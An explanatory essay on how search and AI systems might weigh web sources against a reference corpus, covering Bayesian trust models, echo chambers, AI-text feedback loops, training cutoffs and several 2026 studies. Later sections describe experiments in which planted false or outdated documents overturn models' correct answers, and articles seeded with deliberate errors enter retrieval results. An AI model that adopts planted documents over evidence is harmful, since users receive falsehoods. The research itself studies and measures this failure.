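Some references can reasonably be assumed to be certain. Bovens and Hartmann describe archaeologists who test a dating technique on artefacts into which a reliable stonemason chiselled the dates. If the technique gives the right dates, the archaeologists can trust it more on undated artefacts.

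Often a source can only be checked against a reference that may itself be wrong, and agreement with that reference can lower trust in the source. Suppose both make a claim that beforehand had a 10 percent chance of being true, and that a source answering at random would make it half the time. The match multiplies the odds that the source is truthful by 1.4 if the reference has a 90 percent chance of being truthful, but by 0.29 if that chance is only 20 percent, because then the most likely explanation is that both are guessing.

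### Sources that are systematically wrong

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the worst a source can be is random, so its report never makes a claim less likely. Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere's model also allows for sources that are usually wrong. Olsson (2011), in *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology*, used it to simulate groups of people who exchange information. A source's reliability can be anything from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), and a listener assigns a probability to each value. If t is the average of these values, then

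belief after the report = th / (th + (1 − t)(1 − h))

If a listener thinks a closure has a 10 percent chance of being real (h = 0.1) and that the source is right two-thirds of the time (t = 2/3), a report of the closure raises the listener's belief in it to 18 percent. With t = 1/2, the report doesn't change the belief. With t = 1/3, belief falls to 5 percent, because the listener expects the source to be wrong more often than right.

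In Olsson and Angere's model, the listener also revises t, though less drastically than in Bovens and Hartmann's. If the listener initially considers higher reliabilities proportionally more likely, one report of the closure lowers t from 0.67 to 0.55. The models differ more when a source contradicts itself. Suppose it reports that the light is out, then that it is working, then that it is out again, all about the same day. Bovens and Hartmann's truthful source never errs, so these reports prove that the source is random. In Olsson and Angere's model, the source may still be right most of the time, which describes most real websites better.

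Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, simulated both models. In each run, a source made ten reports on whether one claim was true. The researchers varied the source's reliability and how often the claim was true, each from 0 to 100 percent in steps of five points, and ran each combination 1,000 times. The simulated listeners started with about two-thirds trust in the source and 50 percent belief in the claim. The researchers compared them with a listener whose trust stayed at 0.66 and one who knew the source's true reliability. They scored each listener by the squared difference between its final belief and the truth.

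The two models that revised trust did about equally well, and neither did much better than the listener with fixed trust. All three failed badly with sources that were usually wrong, even though Olsson and Angere's model can represent such sources. A listener who starts with some trust can't distinguish ten matching false reports from ten matching true ones. Starting with no opinion doesn't help, since a listener with t = 1/2 can't learn anything from the source.

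When listeners in Olsson and Angere's model knew how often claims of this kind were true and used that as their prior, their trust came close to the source's true reliability if the claims were nearly always true or nearly always false. Their beliefs about unreliable sources' claims improved too, though large errors remained. But at those same extremes, when sources were very reliable, these listeners did worse than those with fixed trust, because they relied on their expectations so heavily that they virtually ignored the reports. A system with a good reference risks the same mistake when an accurate source reports a rare exception.

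Merdes and colleagues contrast expectation-based updating with outcome-based estimates, which compare a source's past claims with what happened. They conclude that without a record of those outcomes, neither model gives a reliable estimate of how far to trust a source. They leave open how to choose the starting trust, which largely determines whether a listener ever recognizes a consistent liar, and how a listener should carry revised trust from one report to the next.

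### Hume on miracles

The classic defence of discounting improbable reports comes from the 18th-century philosopher David Hume. In a chapter on miracles, Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Experience is our guide to matters of fact, and it supports some expectations much more strongly than others.
2. Hume therefore holds that a wise person "proportions his belief to the evidence".
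3. Our trust in witnesses also comes from experience, which shows that they are sometimes mistaken or dishonest.
4. A miracle goes against experience that has been entirely uniform.
5. So we should believe a report of a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the report to be false.

Hume adds that no report of a miracle has ever met this standard.

The last step corresponds to a comparison in the first table. With one report of the closure, the probability of a false report is 0.225 and that of a true one is 0.075, so Hume's rule is to disbelieve it. Two independent reports give a tie, and three make the closure more likely than not. A claim with a prior of one in a million would need reports from 13 independent sources of this quality to become more likely than not. Hume's argument therefore justifies disbelieving a single report but not discarding it, because the later reports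 outweigh the prior only when combined with the first.

It is also a poor defence of a fixed reference, because mistakes in encyclopedias are common and a report that implies one is nothing like a report of a miracle. Setting h to 0 means assuming that, however many independent witnesses contradict an encyclopedia, they are more likely to all be wrong than the encyclopedia is to contain a misprint.

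A claim isn't suspicious just because it is improbable. Suppose a newspaper prints the winning number of a lottery with ten million equally likely numbers. A truthful newspaper was very unlikely to print that particular number, because the number was very unlikely to win, but a careless newspaper was just as unlikely to print it. The report therefore doesn't change trust in the newspaper, and a reader who was 99 percent sure that the newspaper is truthful should be about 99 percent sure of the number. Hume's rule gives the same answer if the reader compares the chance of that number winning with the chance of this exact misprint, not with the chance of misprints in general.

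### Using the same prior twice

A low prior for the closure reduces both the system's belief in the report and its trust in the site. Bovens and Hartmann's calculation does not count the prior twice, because the prior enters each row of the first table once, and the new trust and the new belief are two sums over the same rows.

A system that scores sites and then weighs their claims counts a claim twice if that claim also affected the site's score. For example, if the system lowers trust in the site to 17 percent because of the report, and then uses 17 percent as p when it weighs the same report, belief in the closure rises to only 13 percent instead of 25. The system can avoid this by leaving the claim out of the site's score while weighing it.

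A subtler version of the problem arises with successive reports. Once the site has reported the closure, trust and belief are linked, because if the site is truthful, the light must be out. A program that stores only the two numbers, 17 and 25 percent, loses this link. The table shows what happens if the site checks the tower again and repeats its report:

| | Trust in the site | Belief in the closure |
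|---|---|---|
| After the first report | 17% | 25% |
| After the second, recalculated from the start | 29% | 36% |
| After the second, using only the stored numbers | 9% | 32% |

When a source repeats a surprising claim, trust in it should rise, since a random source might well have changed its answer. The program instead lowers trust a second time for the same claim.

Merdes and colleagues call the two methods *global* and *local*. The global method recalculates everything from the original priors whenever a report arrives. The local method treats the latest numbers as new priors, which gives some evidence the wrong weight and can make the result depend on the order of the reports. Suppose a site makes two unrelated claims, one with a prior of 90 percent and the other with a prior of 10 percent. A local program that reads the expected claim first gives the surprising one a probability of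 34 percent, which is correct. If it reads the surprising claim first, it gives that claim 25 percent and leaves it there unless it revisits the claim later.

Only the global method fully follows the rules of probability, but Merdes and colleagues object to it too. They doubt that it counts as learning how reliable a source is, because the starting trust keeps its influence however many reports arrive, and the revised trust doesn't affect later changes of belief. Their objection is strongest when all the reports concern one claim. When a site makes many unrelated claims, the global method uses the site's record on some of them to weigh the others, as in the last example.

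### How people revise their trust

*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people follow either model. Participants read short scenarios in which, for example, a nurse specialist or a drug addict recommends either an expected cough remedy (drinking plenty of fluids) or an unexpected one (valium). Some participants rated the claim from 0 to 10 before and after learning who made it. Others rated the source before and after learning the claim. The researchers ran each version twice, first mainly with people from a Swedish university and then with paid online workers.

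| What participants rated | Condition | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim | Reliable source | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| The claim | Unreliable source | −0.72 | −1.73 |
| The source | Expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| The source | Unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

The groups had 99 and 79 people for the claims, and 131 and 79 for the sources. All the changes were clear except the last, which could plausibly have been anything from −0.64 to +0.22. The model offers a possible explanation. Participants who rated the unexpected claims beforehand gave them an average of 3.0 out of 10 in the first sample and 4.3 in the second. If these ratings are roughly probabilities and a is 0.5, one such claim should lower trust from 50 percent to about 37 percent in the first sample, but only to about 46 percent in the second.

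In a further experiment that didn't mention reliability, 416 people each read an expected claim, an unexpected claim or nothing, and then rated a neutral claim from the same source. Ratings were 0.64 points higher after an expected claim than after an unexpected one. Comparisons with the group that read only the neutral claim were inconclusive, so it isn't clear how much of the gap came from expected claims raising trust and how much from unexpected claims lowering it.

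People also restore trust when other sources agree, as the model predicts. In *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018) asked 100 people about a stock market crash, which the participants initially thought 29 percent likely. Their trust in an economist who predicted a crash fell at first, then recovered as two more economists made the same prediction. When participants then learned that all three had studied at the same poor school, their average belief in the crash fell from 65 to 32 percent, and their trust in the economists fell from 62 to 34 percent. The participants treated the shared background as a reason to discount the agreement, though the study used only two scenarios.

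### Bias and lack of expertise

The unreliable sources in Collins and colleagues' experiments made people believe claims less, which fits Olsson and Angere's model better than Bovens and Hartmann's. But people may distrust an addict's advice to take valium because of the addict's motives, which neither model represents. Young and de‐Wit (2025), in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, treat bias and lack of expertise as separate reasons for distrust. In their model, an unbiased expert tells the truth, an unbiased non-expert guesses, and a biased source says whatever suits its side, true or not.

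Suppose a newspaper has a 50 percent chance of being biased and an 80 percent chance of being expert. It praises a government policy that a reader thought equally likely to be good or bad. If the newspaper usually supports the government, the reader's belief that the policy is good should rise to 63 percent. If it usually supports the opposition, that belief should rise to 90 percent, because bias can't explain the praise. A reader who used a single reliability score would reach the same belief in both cases. That reader would also give a lighthouse owner's report that the tower is open the same weight as a report that it has closed, even if the owner sells tours and so has a reason to say it is open.

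In Young and de‐Wit's first study, 145 British participants read dialogues about policies in an imaginary democracy. The sources were construction workers or heads of research institutes who favoured the government, the opposition or neither. Participants judged what a listener should believe, and the model predicted these judgments from their ratings of each source. On a 100-point scale, the average prediction was within 10 points of the average answer in all 12 conditions, and within 5 points in nine. As predicted, sources were more persuasive when they spoke against their own side. The researchers had excluded 79 people, mostly for failing memory checks, but adding back those who failed only those checks weakened the results only slightly.

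The second study tested how 724 people revised their view of a source. They first learned what neutral experts had found about a tax policy, then saw a newspaper's claim about it. The more the evidence contradicted the claim, the more biased and less expert they judged the newspaper to be. Both effects were stronger than the model predicted. The model predicted individuals' judgments of which side the newspaper favoured fairly well (a correlation of 0.58), but its predictions were weaker for expertise (0.38) and poor for the amount of bias (0.16).

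Participants then saw the newspaper's claim about a crime policy. This claim was 11 points more persuasive if the newspaper had switched sides, for example by criticizing the tax policy and praising the crime policy. Belief in the second claim did not differ significantly according to whether the evidence had supported the first. The model had predicted a small effect, which this result doesn't rule out.

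## Can the method cut a system off from correction?

A system that lowers its trust in every source that contradicts its reference corpus may never detect that the corpus is wrong. People sometimes call this *epistemic closure*, in the political sense of a circle of people who admit no evidence from outside. The term has an unrelated meaning in philosophy, where it is the principle that someone who knows one thing, and knows that a second follows from it, can also know the second.

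### Bubbles and echo chambers

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen distinguishes two ways people can fail to learn from outside evidence. In an *epistemic bubble*, relevant voices are missing, often by accident. Someone who gets the news only from friends may hear nothing about subjects that none of them follow. In an *echo chamber*, people hear outside voices but have learned to distrust them. Members trust one another far more than they trust outsiders, and the beliefs they must share to belong include reasons for that distrust.

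An allowlist creates a bubble. If the lighthouse site isn't on the list, the system never reads its claim that the tower opened in 1871. An agreement score creates something closer to an echo chamber, because the system reads the site but rates it less reliable for contradicting the encyclopedia. If the system also drops low-scoring pages before they reach the language model, its users end up in a bubble as well.

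A designer can fix the allowlist by adding the site, but retrieving the site more often does not help if the system rates it as unreliable. Nguyen argues that exposure to outside evidence can even strengthen an echo chamber. If a leader predicts that outsiders will deny the group's beliefs, each denial makes the leader look more trustworthy.

An agreement score can cut a system off from correction. Suppose a historian publishes a page correcting 20 wrong dates in the encyclopedia, with a photograph of the port records for each. The page's agreement rate is zero. If the historian adds 20 more corrections, the system counts them as further evidence that the page is unreliable.

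An agreement score differs from an echo chamber in two ways. Nguyen thinks people probably set up or maintain most echo chambers on purpose, to hold power, whereas a designer can build an agreement score with no such aim. A score also leaves some trust in a site that makes one correction among many ordinary claims. A system that treats its reference as certain comes closest to an echo chamber, because a single contradiction then destroys all trust in a source.

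Choosing sources for their agreement also makes their later agreement less informative. In Nguyen's example, someone who believes in the paleo diet trusts certain people because they believe in it too. Their agreement about the diet adds little evidence, even if each reached the belief independently, because choosing them this way guaranteed that they would agree. The same applies to anything the shared belief implies. If a system picks sites because they date the tower to 1817, those sites will also agree that it is older than a neighbouring tower from 1850.

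### How groups split

On the web, many people and programs judge sources by what they already believe and then pass on what they accept. In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) simulated groups of this kind with Olsson and Angere's model, in which a listener can revise both belief and trust after each report. Every agent starts by giving the same claim a 50 percent chance of being true and expecting a source to be right about two-thirds of the time. In each of 50 rounds, an agent has a 10 percent chance of receiving a report from the world. Agents who are fairly sure of an answer sometimes tell their neighbours, who treat all reports as independent even when several rest on the same evidence.

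The researchers varied the accuracy of the reports agents received from the world (55, 66 or 75 percent) and the size of the group (30, 60 or 90 agents). Some agents used expectation-based updating, while others kept their trust fixed at 0.66. To isolate the effect of communication, the researchers gave each agent a "shadow" that received the same reports from the world but none from other agents.

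Better reports from the world made beliefs more accurate, but expectation-based updating made surprisingly little difference compared with fixed trust. Communication improved accuracy when these reports were good and reduced it when they were poor. Communication helped more consistently when agents received more reports from the world and talked less. Group size had no systematic effect on accuracy.

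Hahn and colleagues counted a group as polarised if at least one agent was over 99.9 percent sure that the claim was true and at least one was equally sure that it was false. Among the shadows, groups with fixed trust never polarised, but some groups with expectation-based updating did. Communication polarised groups even when trust was fixed, and it had a larger effect than updating did. Together, the two could cause more polarisation than the sum of their separate effects, and the problem grew with group size.

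Fixed-trust shadows showed no polarisation, partly because of how it was measured. Each receives about five reports in 50 rounds, but would need at least 11 more reports on one side than on the other to pass 99.9 percent. The general pattern is more robust than this one comparison. It also appeared when the researchers measured the widest gap between agents' beliefs, and when agents received up to five times as many reports.

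These agents aimed only for accuracy, but they ended up on opposite sides because they happened to receive different evidence. Search systems could diverge in the same way if they revise their trust in sources according to what they already accept. A shared fixed reference would prevent this on the subjects it covers, but every system that used it would share its errors.

Hahn's agents tell one another only what they believe. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) found that groups can also split when members share honest data. In their model, scientists choose between treatment A, which they know works half the time, and treatment B, which is better, although they don't know this at first. Scientists who favour B test it and share the results with everyone. Those who favour A keep using it and learn nothing new from it.

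The scientists discount data from colleagues with different beliefs. Let d be the difference between two scientists' probabilities that B is better, and let m be the level of mistrust. When a colleague reports evidence E, a scientist's confidence that E really occurred is

1 − min(1, m·d) × (1 − P(E))

where P(E) is how probable the scientist thought E was beforehand. If m is 0, the scientist accepts the report completely. If m is 2 and the two beliefs differ by 0.5 or more, the confidence equals P(E), so the report has no effect at all.

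Small differences in belief can grow. In one of O'Connor and Weatherall's examples, two scientists start with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 that B is better. The more optimistic one tests B and gets seven successes in ten trials. Both raise their estimates, but the sceptic discounts the result, so the new values are 0.88 and 0.45. The gap has grown from 0.3 to 0.43, so the sceptic will discount the next result even more heavily.

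O'Connor and Weatherall ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with groups of 2 to 20 scientists. Without mistrust, every group reached a consensus, usually the correct one. Across all the settings with mistrust, 40 percent of the runs ended in a true consensus, 10 percent in a false one and 50 percent in a permanent split. These shares depend on the settings chosen, and O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking them too seriously. The more informative result is that more mistrust generally left more scientists with the false belief. Even when mistrust was too weak to cause a permanent split (m = 1), groups took two to three times as long to agree as they did without it. Results were usually even worse when scientists treated a distrusted colleague's data as evidence for the opposite conclusion.

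The sceptics stay wrong because they ignore the data on B and never collect any of their own. A search system would be in the same position if it distrusted the lighthouse site for contradicting the encyclopedia and never checked any of the disputed dates.

*Information and Agreement in the Reputation Game Simulation* (Kainz, Bœhm and colleagues, 2022) also found that agreement and knowledge do not always go together. In its simulation, 50 agents gossiped about one another's honesty and sometimes lied. The ways they came to agree with others were fundamentally different from the ways they became well informed.

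### When AI-written text enters the reference

Language models can create a further loop between a reference and the sources it judges:

1. A model learns from an encyclopedia that the tower opened in 1817.
2. People use the model to write web pages, which repeat the date.
3. The encyclopedia's editors find these pages and cite them as support, or a developer trains a new model on them.
4. A search system uses the new edition or the new model to judge the site that gives 1871.

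The system never revises its reference in this example. But designers occasionally replace references, and the new one can contain text that the old one helped produce.

Selecting sources by agreement could make the loop worse. Suppose an encyclopedia has 1,000 entries, 90 percent of them right, and its builders accept new entries only from sites that agree with at least 95 percent of the existing ones. A flawless site agrees with only 90 percent, so the rule excludes it and mostly admits sites that copied the encyclopedia. If those sites are right about 80 percent of new subjects and each edition adds 1,000 of their entries, the encyclopedia's accuracy falls to 85 percent in the second edition and 83 percent in the third. The flawless site's agreement rate falls by the same amount, although its own accuracy hasn't changed.

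Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested how AI-written pages affect retrieval. They started with ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions with known answers. In each of 20 rounds, they added one article per question, which a language model had written by combining some of the original pages. By the end, AI-written articles made up two-thirds of the documents for each question but about 80 percent of the top ten search results. Answer accuracy stayed at 68 percent with a keyword-based ranker and rose from 68 to 70 percent with one based on a language model.

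The AI-written articles were correct more often than the original pages (67 percent against 52), so this isn't evidence that AI text makes answers worse. The danger is that a system can come to depend on derivative pages without any fall in accuracy that its operators could notice. They might not notice the dependence from an agreement score either, because articles compiled from the original pages will tend to agree with them.

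Yu and colleagues also tested articles in which a model had deliberately replaced facts with plausible errors. With the keyword ranker, these articles made up 19 percent of the top ten results, and answer accuracy fell from 68 to 66 percent. The language-model ranker excluded almost all of them. So a system can be good at rejecting planted errors and still fill its results with derivative text.

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) tested what happens when a model retrieves articles based on its own answers. A model answered a question ten times using web pages. The researchers then had it expand one or more of the answers into articles, made these available for the next round, and repeated the process. For questions that compare things, such as products or restaurants, they called the answers collapsed when all ten named exactly the same ones. For other questions, they called the answers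 collapsed when all the pairs they compared were paraphrases of each other.

Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6 percent ended in collapse, while a control without the new articles showed no collapse. In the most realistic design, the new articles competed with the original pages in a search. In the largest test of that design, which used 742 comparison questions, the share with collapsed answers rose from 7 to 74 percent.

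The models cited articles based on their own answers far more often than other pages. In one analysis, a model cited 38.9 percent of its own articles, compared with 9.4 percent of other AI-written pages and 7.4 percent of human-written ones. Some of this preference was reasonable, because the model's own articles answered the question more directly. But among pages that a judge model rated equally high for directness, organization and relevance, the gap was still 38.2 to 13.3 percent. A system that scores pages by their agreement with its parametric knowledge might have a similar bias, although Druck and Smith measured citations, not trust scores.

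Druck and Smith's result is mainly about lost variety, since they left out factual questions with one correct answer. The game *Half-Life*, for example, was in all ten initial answers about the best video games of all time but had disappeared by round ten. The simulations also included no new human writing, which would probably slow the process. Druck and Smith, who work for a company with its own tool for tracking AI prompts, don't claim to have shown that collapse is already happening on the web.

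AI search systems already cite a lot of AI-written text. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They were able to extract 19,154 of the cited pages, and a detector classified about 16 percent of these as AI-written, ranging from 7 percent for ChatGPT to 28 percent for Copilot. The true figure is probably higher, because the detector missed about 31 percent of a sample of articles from sites that journalists and experts had identified as publishing AI-generated text.

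Druck and Smith estimated a much higher share for ChatGPT, 39 percent in January 2026 and 43 percent in June. Most of their questions compared products and other things, which attract a lot of AI-written marketing, and they counted pages of mixed human and AI text as AI-written. Neither estimate measures how much AI-written text has entered encyclopedias and other reference works, so the size of the full loop is still unknown.

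### Are AI search systems narrowing the web?

If search systems favoured sources that match the same reference corpus, their citations might concentrate on fewer websites. News citations show signs of such concentration. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that the 20 most-cited news sources received 67.3 percent of news citations from OpenAI's models, 31.9 percent from Google's and 28.5 percent from Perplexity's. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) compared AI citations with web traffic across 77 countries. In 67 to 86 percent of countries, AI systems cited a narrower set of outlets than audiences visited.

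Comparisons with ordinary search results suggest otherwise. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that more than 40 percent of the links in AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its results, were missing from the top 100 ordinary results. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) compared AI Overviews, Google's ordinary results and its Gemini model on 11,500 queries. When all three returned sources, AI Overviews and ordinary results overlapped by only 18 percent on average. The AI systems were also less likely to use popular websites or those of governments and universities, which is the opposite of what a preference for established references would produce.

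In Allaham and Diakopoulos's data, 25 websites received 23.8 percent of all citations, with Wikipedia first, while 59 percent of the cited websites appeared only once. An allowlist of just those 25 websites would have excluded 97 percent of the AI-written pages that the detector found, but also about three-quarters of all citations.

Blaming trust scores for these patterns would require more evidence. Grossman and colleagues found, for example, that websites that block Google's AI crawler appear less often in AI Overviews, a difference unrelated to whether their claims match a reference. A designer could measure a score's effect by running the same queries with the score switched on and off.

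### The case for starting with a reference

Defenders of the method can argue that every learner has to start with some beliefs, and that it is rational to distrust sources that contradict well-supported beliefs. O'Connor and Weatherall partly agree. They think it is reasonable to take an uncle's documents about political murders less seriously if he also believes that quartz in the ground will align your aura. Similarly, if someone supports therapy to change people's sexual orientation, Nguyen distrusts them on all social and moral questions.

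Distrust is especially useful when some sources are trying to mislead. O'Connor and Weatherall can't show this benefit with their own model because its simulated scientists are all honest, but they describe an earlier model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner that includes a biased scientist. This scientist tests only the worse treatment and gets inflated results. The other scientists formed significantly better beliefs when they could give less weight to sources whose evidence looked improbable, although the biased scientist still influenced some of them.

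Philosophers disagree about whether epistemic bubbles and echo chambers can be good. Jennifer Lackey argues that the structure of an echo chamber is neutral in itself. Nguyen concedes that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to distrust most people, so a similar pattern of distrust can be appropriate in one setting and disastrous in another. *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* (2022) argues against Lackey and others that all bubbles and echo chambers are intrinsically flawed and that anyone in one should try to escape.

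The defence is right that a system needs a starting point, and that contradicting a good reference is evidence against a source. But members of a bad echo chamber could defend their distrust with the same argument. The argument justifies giving a source less weight at first, but it doesn't justify ignoring evidence that could later show the reference to be wrong.

### How to keep a reference correctable

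A system stays correctable only if contradictions can lead to changes in the reference. It could record each contradiction against the disputed entry as well as against the site. If several independent sites contradicted the date 1817, an editor would check it, even if each site had lost points for disagreeing. After correcting the entry, the editor would have to recalculate the sites' scores, or those with the right date would keep their penalty. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that a neutral group could review the evidence when two camps of scientists distrust each other. For an encyclopedia, this could mean using editors who didn't write the disputed entry.

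The system also needs to keep sampling sources with low scores. In the earlier example, a flawless site ranked below one that was right 80 percent of the time, because the reference was correct on only 70 percent of claims in the flawless site's subject, compared with 90 percent in the other's. If people check 20 yes-or-no claims from each site that contradict the reference, they will find that the flawless site is right on all 20 and the other on about six. They will also find about 26 errors in the reference.

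Rechecking only the disagreements is still a biased way to score sources, but it finds errors in the reference. The system can do it in the background without showing users doubtful pages.

Finally, these checks must use evidence that the same trust score hasn't filtered. If the people checking the tower's date use a search engine that favours pages that agree with the encyclopedia, they will mostly find pages that give the date as 1817. They need evidence chosen in some other way, such as port records or a random sample of pages. In simulations by Hahn and colleagues, better evidence from the world improved accuracy, while the choice between updating and fixed trust made little difference. If those simulations are a good guide, getting evidence in this way matters more than fine-tuning the rule for trust.

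O'Connor and Weatherall suggest distrusting sources whose data persistently differ from most other sources' data, rather than from one's own beliefs. This rule could free a system from an error in its reference, but not if most of the other sources are copies, as AI-written pages may be.

Druck and Smith list several possible remedies for loops in AI-written text, though they haven't tested them. A search system could filter out AI-written pages, choose more varied results or let the model rely more on its parametric knowledge. Filtering is difficult because AI detectors are easy to fool and a single article that slips through can be enough to start a collapse. Detectors also can't catch a page that a person wrote using facts from a chatbot. Relying more on parametric knowledge might restore variety, but it would make the model's own errors harder to correct.

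A more direct safeguard is to keep dated copies of the reference and a record of the evidence for each entry. An editor could then see whether the pages cited for 1817 go back to a port record or only to an earlier edition of the encyclopedia.

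## What happens when the world changes after the reference is fixed?

A reference corpus can be entirely correct when it is fixed and become wrong later, because officials leave and laws change. Suppose the reference is an encyclopedia that was entirely correct two years ago, and one in ten of its facts has changed since. A website that has kept up with every change now agrees with it on 90 percent of claims. A second website that was also correct two years ago but hasn't been updated since agrees on 100 percent, although only 90 percent of its claims are still true. The second site shares the encyclopedia's errors because both describe the same moment in the past, so an old reference can break the assumption of independent errors even when nobody has copied.

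A language model that judges pages by its parametric knowledge has the same problem. Its training text ends at a *cutoff date*, and the user can't see how old a learned fact is.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A few hours later, WIRED asked several chatbots why, and Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* relays their answers. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers, also denied the capture. It said that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that claims to the contrary probably came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios".

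WIRED attributed the error to the training cutoff, which for that version of ChatGPT was September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). It put the same question to ChatGPT on January 5, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the system had failed to search the first time. Chatbots don't search for every question, because searching is slow and expensive, and an automatic router decides when to do it. Perplexity's spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, this meant that the system used less computation on the answer and may have relied on old data.

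The two explanations are compatible. The cutoff explains why ChatGPT's parametric knowledge still placed Maduro in office, and a missing search would explain why nothing corrected it. The Tow Center's test is good evidence but not proof, since many more reports were online by January 5 than in the first hours after the raid. A system that searched in those hours might have found only a few reports and rated them unreliable.

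If ChatGPT found the reports but its parametric knowledge overrode them, the agreement test failed, and the designer's remedy is to change how the system weighs sources against its reference. If ChatGPT never searched, it had no sources to evaluate, so a trust score could not have helped. The remedy is then to make the system search whenever a question might concern something recent, even when the model's confidence in its answer is high.

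Both chatbots also made the simpler mistake of treating an event as false when their training data didn't cover it. A record that Maduro was president in late 2025 doesn't contradict a report that soldiers captured him in January 2026.

### Searching without reading

Even a system that searches the web can give an outdated answer. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, about 225 facts that had changed after February 16, 2026, such as which club a footballer plays for. It searched every time, but in 54 percent of cases it opened no page and relied on the extracts in the search results. In one case it confirmed that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over, and cited an old article on PayPal's own site.

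The researchers then gave Luna and six configurations of open models the same stored search results. When a model opened no page, 6.4 percent of its answers were out of date, compared with 1.3 percent when it cited a page it had opened. Putting the right page in the prompt helped further. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, endorsed an athlete's former club in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the page itself, and in none when the prompt included it.

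Parametric knowledge probably isn't the only cause of these errors. For 70 percent of the sports facts, at least one extract in the search results still gave the old club.

### When memory and documents disagree

Three experiments from the summer and autumn of 2026 separate a model's memory from the text it is given. The first, *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026), tested only the memory of four small open models, using 8,746 cases in which one person succeeded another in a post such as head of state or chief executive. When the question gave no date, the models rated the earlier holder as the more likely answer in 53 to 54 percent of cases.

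In many of those cases the model may not have learned the newer name. The researchers therefore kept only the cases in which a model could produce the newer name when the question included a date. In 4 to 10 percent of these, the model gave the old name when asked without a date and the newer name when asked with one, so it had learned both facts but stated the wrong one when the question had no date. Starting the question with a phrase such as "As of 2024" brought out the newer name in 61 to 81 percent of these conflicts, partly because the researchers had used dated questions to identify them. Copying the model's internal state at a single layer from the dated question into the undated one switched the answer in 72 to 85 percent of cases.

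The opposite problem occurs when the model's memory is right and a retrieved document is out of date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end the doctrine that courts should defer to federal agencies. A 2020 guide that describes this doctrine was accurate when written but is wrong now.

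The researchers showed each model an outdated document and counted only the questions it had answered correctly without any document. On medical questions, the outdated document turned 30 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers and 37 percent of Qwen2.5 7B's into wrong or unclear ones. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their own knowledge, the figures rose to 66 and 75 percent. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92 percent of the questions correctly unaided, but a single outdated document still overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. Up-to-date documents corrected 97 to 100 percent of the open models' wrong medical answers.

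These models would have done better to use their parametric knowledge as a reference, because it was newer than the document. Always preferring the document fails here, just as always preferring memory fails on the Maduro question.

The third experiment removed most of the model's memory of facts. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text in which a program had replaced the names of people, places and other entities with labels such as PERSON184. On one set of factual questions without supporting text, a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained this way was 3.7 percent accurate, compared with 33.8 percent for an ordinary model. When the prompt contained the relevant facts, the anonymized model was more accurate, at 45.6 percent compared with 38.9. In a similar test with passages retrieved from Wikipedia, it scored 44.9 percent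 compared with 35.7, and it declined to answer 19 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the ordinary model.

Those tests involved weak or missing evidence, not false evidence. A model with almost no stored information about named people can't reject news for contradicting that information, but it also can't use it to detect false claims.

### Accepting falsehoods and rejecting news

A system that compares documents with a reference can accept a false document or reject a true one. Lai and Huang (2026) measured both errors on the same questions in *FutureBench*. For each of 3,629 questions about news events, a language model wrote one passage supporting the true answer and another supporting a plausible false one. In the main prompt, they warned the tested models that the passage might be wrong and told them to give the answer they believed. Some events happened before the models'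 cutoff dates and some after.

| Model | False answer accepted, before cutoff | True answer not given, before cutoff | False answer accepted, after cutoff | True answer not given, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80% | 23% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 17% | 89% | 18% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82% | 16% | 94% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43% | 8% | 92% | 13% |
| o4-mini | 34% | 14% | 81% | 14% |
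| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | – | 72% | 28% |

The columns for true passages include cases where the model declined to answer, so outright rejection of true evidence is rarer than those columns indicate. The models accept falsehoods far more often than they fail to use the truth, especially for events after the cutoff, where they have almost nothing to compare the passage with. Missing knowledge has a similar effect before the cutoff, where GPT-5.1 accepted 33 percent of the false answers to questions it could answer from memory and 76 percent of the false answers to questions it couldn't. This is good evidence that a reference helps to block falsehoods on the subjects it covers. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates may differ for newer ones.

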